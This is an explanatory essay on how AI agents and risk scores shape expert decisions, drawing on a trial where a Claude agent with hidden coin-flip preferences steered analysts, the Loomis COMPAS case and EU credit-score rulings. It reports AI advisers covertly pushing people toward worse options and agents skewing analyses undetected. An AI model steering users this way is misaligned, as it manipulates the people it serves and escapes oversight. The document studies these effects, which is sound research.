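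Analysts also gave up views they had already stated. In 38 cases, an analyst expressed a preference before the agent mentioned its own. The analyst switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with 6 per cent when it agreed. The estimated effect of disagreement is 53 percentage points (*p* < 0.001). 新智元 reports that one analyst read the background material for more than 40 minutes and wrote a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code but recommended different options for two of the choices, and the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

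### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the analysts answered questions about why they had chosen each option, without being able to look back at their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, unlike the pilots who recalled evidence of a fire that had never appeared. But 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer.

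Fifty-two per cent of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who followed the agent's preferences on all four analytical choices rated their confidence in their recommendation at 71 out of 100 on average, compared with 73 for those who departed from them at least once, so a manager could not have used confidence to identify the analysts who had deferred.

It would be unfair to conclude that 85 per cent of the analysts concealed the agent's role, because the questions asked why they had chosen an option, and most people answer such a question with an argument rather than its source. They may also have thought the agent's role was obvious, since everybody in the group had used it. When the researchers asked directly whose recommendation it was, nearly half did not claim it as mainly their own. Turner, a data scientist, concludes only that asking people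 how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. The same difficulty existed before AI. The Transmitter reports that estate agents whose valuations followed manipulated listing prices largely denied the influence.

### Limits of the trial

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. A researcher who has seen early results can choose a method that favours them. This is unlikely to explain an effect of 72 points, but it is another reason to be cautious about the weaker results.

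All the analysts had experience with causal inference, the statistical study of causes and effects, and had passed a test on it. But they knew little about farming, and just under a third had at most two years' experience as analysts. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026), none of experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. The trial had 50 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between novices and veterans.

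The client was also fictional and the data synthetic, so a bad recommendation would have harmed no farmers. *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* (Lasser, 2026) suggests that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them or when the bias does not conflict with their own, and describes the farming task as fairly low-stakes and value-neutral. An analyst who had spent years defending yield per hectare to a real board might have resisted more. But plenty of real statistical work is about as dull, and analysts do it under more time pressure.

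Telling analysts to work without AI may not be a good solution. Eleven others did the same task unaided, and six of them made serious errors of method or coding, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. But these 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or effort. The comparison also favors an agent that Anthropic sells. Still, an agent can prevent ordinary mistakes while also influencing choices in which no option is a mistake.

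This distinction may also explain why expertise seems to help in some settings. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports on 20 professionals who used an agent for a data-science hiring test. Participants who delegated more work to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, while experts more often broke up the task and checked the agent's work. Expertise helps someone recognise an invalid solution, but it offers less protection when both options are valid and the agent has argued well for one of them.

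### Whether the analysts were reasonably persuaded

The trial shows that the agent's assigned preference changed the analysts' choices, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to be influenced. Suppose an analyst has no preference between the two measures of productivity. The agent points out that a farm can raise its yield by spending more than the extra crop is worth. This is a good point, and it makes her slightly favour yield per unit of cost, so she chooses it. If the agent had instead pointed out that operating costs depend on fuel prices, which the advisers do not control, she might reasonably have chosen yield per hectare. Because she started out indifferent, a small change in her opinion has a large effect on her choice.

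*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) supports this reading. It describes an experiment with 1,500 people in 30 kinds of decision. The AI disproportionately offered points that favoured what people already thought, yet on average its advice moved them away from their initial leanings. The paper attributes this to the information in the advice, which generally had more effect than the flattery. People who change their minds after talking to an AI may therefore be doing so simply because they learned something.

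But people can also find bad advice persuasive. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, such as a product that locked the buyer into a subscription. These advisers shifted people's preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points, yet between 76 and 87 per cent of participants called them helpful. People's satisfaction with an argument is therefore weak evidence that the argument is good.

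The farming trial contains some evidence of passive acceptance too. In 39 per cent of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In 77 per cent, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had expressed one. But indifference does not easily explain the few cases in which analysts switched from a view they had already stated. Some analysts probably found the agent's argument convincing, and others probably went along with it to get the work done. The researchers leave both possibilities open.

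The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Nobody had told the analysts that it was arguing for one side, and none of them suspected it. If they had known, they would have had good reason to ask for the opposing case.

### Whether an unnamed source makes a decision opaque

Suppose an analyst adopts the agent's argument and writes in her report, "We used yield per unit of cost because members care about profit." There is a good case that this is not opaque at all. The board can assess the argument on its merits, which don't depend on who thought of it. Analysts take most of their ideas from textbooks, teachers and colleagues without always naming them. And if the agent's argument convinced her, repeating it is an honest account of what caused her decision.

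The board may also want to know why she chose cost rather than land area. Her sentence gives a good reason for using cost, but there was an equally good reason for using land area, and she would probably have written that one if the coin had landed differently. The full explanation is that the agent happened to present only the argument for cost. Someone who reads only her report would assume that she had compared the two measures and found cost more suitable.

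The missing source also matters when the board decides how much weight to give her recommendation. It may have hired her for her independent judgement. If a second analyst used the same agent and reached the same conclusion, the board might treat the agreement as confirmation, as the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did with an AI's reading of a shadow they had already seen.

Whether this is judgement opacity therefore depends on what the board needs to know. The board needs little beyond the argument to assess whether the measure is defensible, but it also needs to know about the agent to assess whether an expert independently preferred that measure. Organisations usually ask for an expert's signature to be assured of that independent preference, so the objection to unnamed sources seems stronger in practice.

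Naming the agent would not have removed all of the opacity. An analyst who wrote "Claude recommended this measure" would have told the board where to look, but neither she nor the board could have learned from this that the recommendation came from a coin flip. Only the researchers knew the hidden instructions. That part of the opacity was organisational, so the analyst could not have corrected it by being honest.

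### Agents that start with their own beliefs

An agent can favour one option even when nobody has assigned it a preference. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. Other studies from 2026 examined where such preferences come from and how they affect an analysis.

In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave agents identical numbers under different labels. In one task, 20,000 synthetic health records contained an exposure that raised the risk of throat cancer, which Yang labelled as alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or "X". Yang had measured the agents' prior beliefs by repeatedly asking them which of two such claims was more likely. Two other tasks concerned election manipulation and military forecasts. Four agents, including one based on Claude Opus 4.8, the model used in the farming trial,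 completed 1,800 runs in the main experiment.

In all three tasks, agents most often reached a positive conclusion when it fitted their prior beliefs, and least often when it contradicted them. Some also changed their analysis when the labels changed. In the medical task, an analyst had to decide whether to adjust for doctor's visits and medication after the exposure. Adjusting for them hid part of the real harm, so a belief about vaccines or alcohol could affect the result through a seemingly technical choice. When Yang gave the agents less freedom to make such choices, the differences shrank but did not disappear.

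Analysts can reasonably use prior beliefs. Suppose a set of records is three times as likely if an exposure causes cancer as if it does not. An analyst who starts at even odds should end at 75 per cent, and one who starts at 10 per cent should end at 25. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. But someone who asks an agent what a dataset shows may get an answer that mixes the data with the agent's prior beliefs, with no record of what those beliefs were. If the agent started out doubting that the exposure causes cancer, a health agency that shared those doubts and applied them to the answer would count them twice.

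Reviewers may not be able to detect the mixture. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) assigned agents opposing beliefs on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap widened as the agents decided what to try next, and again when they chose which result to report.

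On immigration, the final gap between the two sides was 0.020, compared with 0.028 between human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap appeared even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real connection between immigration and welfare attitudes. Yet 137 of the 160 reports passed an AI review for major errors of method, and most human reviewers approved 31 of the 40 they examined. Reviewers saw one defensible analysis and could not know about the other 99.

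Miao and colleagues propose comparing a reported result with the range of results that defensible analyses could produce. Their "m-value" is the probability that such an analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents run and record many plausible analyses. The comparison could reveal an unusual choice, but if the agents share a preference, their common choice may look ordinary.

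Agents do not always skew an analysis so easily. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes a test that instructed two agents to pick, from the defensible approaches, the result that best fitted a hypothesis. Their estimates barely moved, although one agent's verdicts on the hypothesis did change. The size of the effect probably depends on the task and how much choice it allows.

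An agent's prior beliefs and analysts' deference can also combine to make separate analyses agree more often. Analysts working alone might split evenly between the two measures of productivity. If they all used an agent that prefers yield per hectare, and responded to it as the analysts in the trial did, about 86 in 100 would choose that measure. Two analysts working separately would then agree on the measure about 76 per cent of the time instead of 50. An ordinary agent may argue less insistently than one instructed to take a side, so the real increase could be smaller. But when the two did agree, a board that received both reports would see two experts give sensible reasons for the same choice, and probably neither report would mention the agent.

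## The Loomis sentence and the dispute over whether judges are more transparent than algorithms

Researchers in the farming trial could measure an AI's influence because they had set its preferences by coin flip. A court reviewing a single sentence has no such comparison and must rely on the record and the judge's own account. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide whether a judge could use a risk score calculated by a secret method at sentencing, and accepted the judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without the score. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether such statements make human decisions more transparent than algorithmic ones.

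### High risk on three bar charts

Prosecutors in La Crosse County accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The plea agreement dismissed the other three charges but allowed the judge to consider them at sentencing.

The judge, Scott Horne, received a background report with results from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool. The company Northpointe had designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. It uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks from 1 to 10: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored as high risk on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe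 a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison.

Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a "high risk to the community". He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He also believed the prosecution's account of the shooting and treated the shooting as a serious aggravating factor. The sentences totaled six years in prison and five years of supervision after release.

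Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of the score violated due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedure. Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret, so he could not check whether the score was accurate. He also objected that the score described groups of offenders rather than him, and that it took his sex into account. David Thompson, an expert witness for the defence, testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

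Horne rejected the request. He said that he had used COMPAS to corroborate what he had already concluded from the crime and Loomis's history, and that without it the sentence "would have been exactly the same".

### The court's limits and warnings

Loomis appealed, and all seven justices of the state supreme court upheld the sentence (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing*, 2016). Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote for the court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) that Loomis could check much of the information behind his score. His report listed 21 questions and answers, including how many times police had arrested him (12). He could correct a wrong answer or argue that other facts made the score misleading. But he could not tell whether 11 arrests instead of 12 would have changed his score, as a defendant could with a pretrial score built from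 published points.

The secrecy also kept both sides from proving how COMPAS took sex into account. Loomis contended that it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state contended that it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. The court nevertheless concluded that accounting for sex made the scores more accurate. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote separately that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. Over her objection, the court had also refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

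Bradley set limits on the use of the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They may consider them when assessing whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but the score may not determine the answer. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any background report with a COMPAS score must state these limits and warn that:

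- Northpointe keeps the formula secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- Northpointe developed it for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

The limits are hard to apply, because a judge who finds that supervision would be unsafe has usually also decided on prison. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. A transcript is unlikely to show which a judge did.

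The warnings may not have much effect either. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested them in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, using 878 Americans with jury experience and fifty past cases with known outcomes. According to Max Planck Law, the warnings changed people's estimates of reoffending risk and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. People also didn't get better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. Plainer wording and information about the predictions' low accuracy made essentially no difference.

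Judges might respond differently from lay people, and sentencing differs from bail. But the warnings would probably still fail, because a judge who reads that COMPAS may overstate the risk of minority offenders does not learn by how much, or whether it did so for the person in court.

### How the score was computed and how much it weighed

Loomis could not find out how COMPAS turned his answers into a high score. This model opacity had an organisational cause, since Northpointe knew the formula and chose not to disclose it. The task may not have required a complex formula. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted about as well as COMPAS.

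He also could not find out how much the score had influenced Horne. The supreme court concluded, largely from Horne's own explanation, that he had given it "little or no weight". Horne may well have been right, since he had other strong reasons for a prison sentence, but a sincere judge could be wrong about how much a score influenced him.

Suppose, in an invented version of the case, that the judge rules out probation whenever he thinks a defendant is at least 70 per cent likely to reoffend. If he estimates the risk at 80 per cent from the crime and the defendant's history, and the score raises his estimate to 90, the score does not change the outcome. If he estimates it at 65 per cent and the score raises this to 80, the defendant goes to prison because of the score. But once his estimate is 80 per cent, the judge may remember the history as having been enough by itself. He would then say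 at the later hearing, in both versions, that the score made no difference.

Horne described the score as corroboration, but COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, which he had already considered. If he treated the score as independent support, he counted some of the same arrests twice, much as radiologists double-counted a shadow on an X-ray when an AI's assessment also relied on it.

The uncertainty about Horne's reasoning also made COMPAS's secret formula harder to challenge. The justices accepted that the score had not changed the sentence, so they could uphold the sentence without knowing whether the score was accurate. If Horne had said that COMPAS added a year, he would have broken the limits the court was setting. A judge's account of his own thinking, which is hard to check, can therefore protect a model from review. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, according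 to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

### The argument that algorithms face a double standard

Some philosophers think that cases like this one lead people to demand too much of algorithms. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object to proposals that would require access to a system's inner workings. In 2018, for example, a House of Lords committee wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in areas such as law and medicine, even if it was less accurate. Judges and doctors only have to give reasons for their decisions, and nobody asks them to reveal how their brains reached them.

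Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining behaviour. A physical explanation refers to matter and forces, a design explanation to how the parts of a system work together, and an intentional explanation to beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she wants to save money for a house, her friends can understand why without knowing anything about her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think judges' reasons have the same form, though they involve more beliefs, and that algorithms should give similar kinds of explanations.

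Their evidence that human reasons are unreliable comes mostly from law. Research has found that prejudicial news coverage affects judges and jurors similarly, even when they try to be impartial. A judge may decide what outcome is fair and then search for a precedent to justify it. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, and they review discretionary decisions only within narrow limits. Even when a judge states how much weight each factor received, the process that produced those weights remains hidden.

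Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, and they suggest disclosing how much weight an algorithm gave each factor or what would have changed its result. A driver might learn that she would have qualified for the cheapest insurance if she had driven less at night. Loomis received no such explanation. A list of weights might have shown Horne that COMPAS was counting the arrests he had already counted, though it would not have told Loomis how much the score mattered to Horne.

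They compare a person with an algorithm, but Loomis had to understand both. If explanations of a score and judges' accounts of their own reasoning are each accurate in 80 per cent of cases, and their errors are independent, both will be accurate in only 64 per cent of cases. An assisted decision can therefore be harder to understand than one made by either alone, even if the judge and the algorithm meet the same standard. More accurate accounts from judges would help as much as more accurate explanations of the score, so this alone is not a reason to demand more of the algorithm.

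### Experiments on mistaken self-explanations

Psychologists have more direct evidence that people misreport their reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed research suggesting that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People sometimes do not notice what influenced them, and sometimes notice it without realising that it had an effect. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They chose the pair on the far right much more often than the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that position had mattered.

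Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behaviour with general theories about what usually causes it. Such explanations can be correct. For example, a judge who cites the seriousness of a crime is probably right that it mattered. But a stranger who knew only what generally matters at sentencing could have given the same explanation, so it reveals little about that judge's thinking.

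The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon were less pessimistic. In a debate with Nisbett and Wilson, described in Hurlburt's *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (1990), they held that people can accurately report the thoughts they are attending to while they work. If they are right, Horne's remarks at sentencing, which listed the risk assessment among his reasons, may deserve more trust than his later statement about what he would have done without COMPAS.

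In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published an experiment in which participants looked at photographs of two faces, chose the more attractive one and then explained their choice with the photograph in front of them. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most participants did not notice the switch and explained why they had preferred the rejected face. The researchers called this choice blindness.

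The experiment shows that people can give fluent and sincere reasons for a choice they never made, but not that their reasons for real choices are false, because nobody asked them to explain the original choice before the switch. Comparing strangers' faces matters much less than sentencing. A judge would presumably notice if a clerk changed probation to six years in prison, but a small change in how much a score counts would be much easier to miss. The analysts in the farming trial are closer to judges, because they gave sensible reasons for professional choices and rarely mentioned the agent that had influenced them.

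Zerilli and colleagues do not cite Nisbett and Wilson or the choice blindness experiments, though others who defend the same position do. These experiments support Zerilli and colleagues' claim that the reasons people give for their decisions can be wrong, but they do not measure how often this happens in court.

### Why people think they understand judges

*The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) suggests that people overestimate how well they understand human decisions, which may explain why they complain more about algorithms than about judges, even if judges are also opaque. In three experiments with about 400 people each, participants read about a decision made by either a person or an algorithm. Half rated their understanding straight away, from 1 to 7. The other half first had to explain in detail how the decision was made, which tends to reveal gaps in what people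 know. In the first experiment, the algorithm was COMPAS.

| Average understanding, from 1 to 7 | Without explaining first | After explaining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge assessing the risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
| Recruiter assessing a video interview | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
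| Radiologist diagnosing from an MRI scan | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

People who had not yet tried to explain the process thought they understood the judge much better than COMPAS. Those who had tried rated their understanding of the two almost equally. The recruiter kept a clearer advantage, so some of that advantage may reflect real understanding.

Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to projection. People imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume another person makes it in much the same way. They are less likely to assume this about an algorithm.

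To test this, the researchers told some participants that assessing a defendant's risk is easy and that ordinary people are good at it. They told others that it is hard and that ordinary people are bad at it. Everyone rated their understanding of the judge or the algorithm before and after trying to explain the process. For the judge, the rating dropped by 1.38 points among those who thought the task was easy and by only 0.48 among those who thought it was hard. For the algorithm, the corresponding drops of 0.72 and 0.91 did not differ significantly.

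This test has a weakness: judges are people, so participants who read that people are good at the task may have drawn a conclusion about judges without imagining themselves in the role. A further experiment avoids this problem by having some participants describe how they differed from a radiologist before rating their understanding of one. Their rating then fell by 0.36 points when they had to explain the radiologist's process, compared with 1.06 for people who had not thought about the differences. The same exercise had no significant effect for an algorithm.

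In *Understanding, Explaining, and Utilizing Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Romain Cadario, Chiara Longoni and Carey Morewedge found a similar illusion in medicine. People believed they understood doctors' decisions better than algorithms', and this made them less willing to use an algorithm. Brief explanations of how the algorithm worked made them more willing. As in the apartment price experiment, greater willingness to use the algorithm does not necessarily mean that they could tell when it was wrong.

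These experiments help explain why people demand more transparency from algorithms, but the demand could still be justified. Bonezzi and colleagues overstate the similarity between judges and algorithms when they write that judges have no obligation to explain how they decide. Wisconsin's appeal courts can overturn a sentence if the judge did not explain the reasons for it. Bonezzi and colleagues also write that the score partly determined the length of Loomis's sentence, which Horne denied.

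No participant rated a judge who used COMPAS. If projection is the cause, a judge's involvement might make people feel they understand the whole decision, including the part that comes from the score. An organisation could then make its decisions seem more understandable by having a person sign them, even if nobody could explain them any better.

### Stated reasons as commitments

In 2022 the philosopher Uwe Peters defended the reasons people give for their decisions, without assuming that people know their own minds well. When people state a reason, others expect them to act on it in future and criticise them if they do not, so they try to live up to it. Philosophers call this mindshaping. Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant because she dislikes his manner, but sincerely tells him that he lacks experience. If she then hires someone with even less experience, her colleagues will call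 her inconsistent. To avoid this, she may begin to select applicants by experience, so that the reason she gave becomes true of her later decisions even though it was false of the first.

Later work on choice blindness gives this some support. People who had explained why they preferred the switched face tended to choose that face when they saw the pair again. In another experiment, participants received false feedback about their ratings of a political statement. Many accepted the altered rating as their own and defended it. The change in their views could last at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons.

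Most model explanations have no such effect on the model. They often come from a separate program that changes the inputs slightly and measures how the output changes. Such an explanation might attribute a prediction of reoffending to age when the model had used ethnicity, because the two were correlated in the data. The model would not start using age as a result, so the explanation would stay wrong until a developer corrected it. The contrast is weaker for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, since that text can influence the answer.

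Peters accepts that people do not always keep to their stated reasons, and knew of no study comparing how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions. He expects self-regulation to work best where others check for consistency, as in medicine and law. The caseworkers in Douglas County are a counterexample, at least over a short period, because they applied their criticisms of the risk score only when the score contradicted their own judgment.

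Even when self-regulation works, it mainly benefits people sentenced later. Horne's statement may have committed him to giving similar sentences to similar offenders with low COMPAS scores, but it could not show Loomis why he had received six years.

Assisted decisions also limit what people can commit themselves to. A judge can commit to treating every high COMPAS score as a reason against probation, but that commits him to whatever the formula measures. Bradley noted that tools like COMPAS keep changing. If a new version gave more weight to unemployment, the judge would start sending more unemployed people to prison. He would still be following his stated reason, but he would treat similar defendants differently than he had before.

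Peters adds that experts' intuitions can rest on good reasons they have since forgotten. An experienced doctor may recognise a disease at once because she learned its signs step by step as a student. This is a fair point about people trained without a model, but someone who has always worked with one may have formed habits from its outputs, and those habits would be no better founded than the model.

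### When people need to know how a system works

*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) also defends a double standard, but it starts from the machine. Its main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The aircraft's stability system depended heavily on a single sensor, and when that sensor failed, the system pushed the nose down. An intentional explanation would be that the system "believed" the aircraft was climbing too steeply. This is true in a sense, but it gives an engineer no way to prevent the next crash, because it leaves out the fact that one faulty sensor could produce that "belief".

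Günther and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that design explanations matter for people too, for example when a neurological condition causes someone to swear involuntarily. But developers usually have better access to an algorithm's design than anyone has to a brain's, and can change it more easily, so they are more responsible for how the algorithm behaves.

This argument applies well to Loomis. Thompson's complaint that nobody knew which population COMPAS used for comparison was about the tool's design, and a list of reasons for Loomis's score would not have answered it. The argument also applies to Allegheny County, where screeners often resisted wrong scores without discovering the fault behind them. When a person and a model decide together, the person's good reasons can even make a fault harder to notice, because it leads to fewer bad decisions.

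Their other argument concerns models whose internal features have no everyday meaning. An image classifier might detect dogs by multiplying and dividing the colour values of several pixels. That calculation need not correspond to any belief about legs or fur, so any explanation in ordinary terms is an approximation that may be wrong. They argue that only a design explanation is available in such cases.

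That may be true, but it does less to help the people affected. A defendant could receive every weight in a neural network and still not know why his score was high. The argument supports avoiding such models at sentencing more than it supports publishing their weights. It also has little bearing on COMPAS if four readable facts can predict about as well.

### Familiar and unfamiliar errors

Even if human and machine reasons are equally unreliable, the hidden processes behind them may not be equally dangerous. Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that human thinking is opaque in ways that are stable and similar from person to person, and that people have long experience of how others go wrong. AI systems differ in their data, design and goals, and they change quickly, so they may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. Hill concludes that holding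 AI to a higher standard is not a double standard, since people would demand the same of humans who were equally strange.

"Stable and uniform" overstates the consistency of the bail judges described earlier, whose decisions often departed from their own habits and whose skill varied widely. But Hill's main point does not require people to be predictable in each case. Lawyers know to ask whether a judge was prejudiced, tired or influenced by the news, but they may not know what to ask about a new model.

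A human decision-maker can solve this problem by rejecting bad advice only if the advice looks strange. A judge would question a recommendation to imprison someone for an unpaid parking fine, but a score of 8 out of 10 looks the same whether it comes from a long criminal record or from a form of discrimination nobody has thought to test for. The judge may then justify the score with a familiar reason, such as the defendant's history, and an appeal court would find nothing unusual in the transcript.

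## European law on credit scores and human oversight

In Wisconsin, a judge made the decision with a score as advice. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people its strongest rights when no human considers their case. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application without human involvement.

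An organisation may decide automatically only if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The person must still be able to have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

These rules target decisions made without a person, so an organisation might try to avoid them by having an employee approve every result. European data protection regulators adopted guidelines in 2018 that rule out this token involvement by requiring the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. But the word "solely" in the rules still excludes most decisions in which a judge, doctor or official really weighs a recommendation.

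### When a credit score counts as a decision

A person can also take part in a decision but have little influence on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics, and supplies the scores to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to delete some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

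A court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether a credit score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU ruled in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, that the score is one if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The judges reached this answer in three steps. The GDPR does not define "decision", and they thought the word broad enough to include a calculated probability. SCHUFA produced that probability by automated processing alone. The probability also affected people significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

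The judges also worried about a gap in protection that would leave OQ with a right to an explanation but no way to get one. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it had not made a decision. The bank could not explain the score, because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

If a bank refuses almost everyone with a low score, whatever else it knows about them, the outcome is practically settled once the agency has calculated the score. The judges therefore treated the agency's calculation of the score as the legal decision, instead of the bank's refusal. They also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so a score of this kind is unlawful even if nobody objects, unless one of the three exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided a valid exception, because that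 law regulated how lenders used scores but not how agencies calculated them.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a German site for legal commentary, points out that the result depends on a factual finding about what banks do with low scores. The CJEU did not set a percentage of cases in which a bank must follow the score for it to count as a decision. The same score could therefore be a decision if SCHUFA sends it to a bank that always follows it, but only information if the bank does not. This means SCHUFA would have to know how each bank uses its scores to know its own legal duties.

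A refusal rate is also imperfect evidence that the score caused the refusals. Suppose banks refuse 96 of 100 applicants with low scores. If loan officers would have refused 90 of those 96 because of their debts, without seeing the scores, the score changed the outcome for only six. The judgment treats the score as decisive in either case. That seems reasonable for a court that wants to close a gap, since an applicant cannot show what a bank would have done without the score.

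### What a useful explanation contains

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) addresses what an explanation of a credit score should look like, a question left open by the SCHUFA judgment, which helped to settle who has to give one. A mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained the assessment properly. The agency had told her little more than that it gave certain facts about her "equal weighting".

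CK then tried to have the ruling enforced. The Vienna court that heard her case noticed that the score the agency had disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, so the agency had apparently told the phone company something different. Even a clear explanation of the disclosed score might have told her nothing about why she had no phone contract.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the agency should hand over the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the agency should also supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

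The CJEU instead held that people have a real right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The person must be able to understand which of their data the agency used and how, even if the calculation is complicated. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. It added that if CK's real profile differed from the one she had received, the agency had to explain how it had arrived at the real one.

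The judges' scepticism about formulas fits the apartment price experiment, in which people who saw a model's coefficients did not make better estimates. But the expert also had a point, because an explanation can be easy to understand and still be impossible for the person receiving it to check. If the agency tells CK that she would have passed with two more years at the same address, she can understand this at once but cannot verify it. A specialist could verify it with the formula and a list of other people's scores. The agency may therefore have to provide two documents, one that is easy to follow and one that is easy to verify.

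The judgment allows for some checking, mainly when the agency claims secrecy. An agency that wants to protect a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access that would reveal a trade secret, and the judges held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule. SCHUFA's blanket refusal to disclose its factors would be hard to defend after this ruling. Northpointe, by contrast, never had to show its COMPAS formula to the Wisconsin justices, even in confidence.

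### Both judgments applied to one refused loan

In an invented example, Anna applies to a bank for an €8,000 loan. The bank orders a score from a credit agency and requires at least 60 points. The agency gives her 35 points for her income, 10 for two years at her address and 15 for her long history with one bank, then subtracts 12 for an unpaid phone bill, which leaves her with 48.

Suppose the bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants who score below 60, and refuses Anna. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the agency has probably made an automated decision about her, so it needs one of the three exceptions to do so lawfully and owes her an explanation. Under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, a list of points might not be enough if she could not follow it. It would be better for the agency to tell her that it used her income, address, banking history and the phone bill, and that she would have reached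 60 without the bill. Five years at the same address would have earned her another 10 points but left her below 60. Anna now knows to check the bill, and discovers that it belongs to a previous tenant with the same surname.

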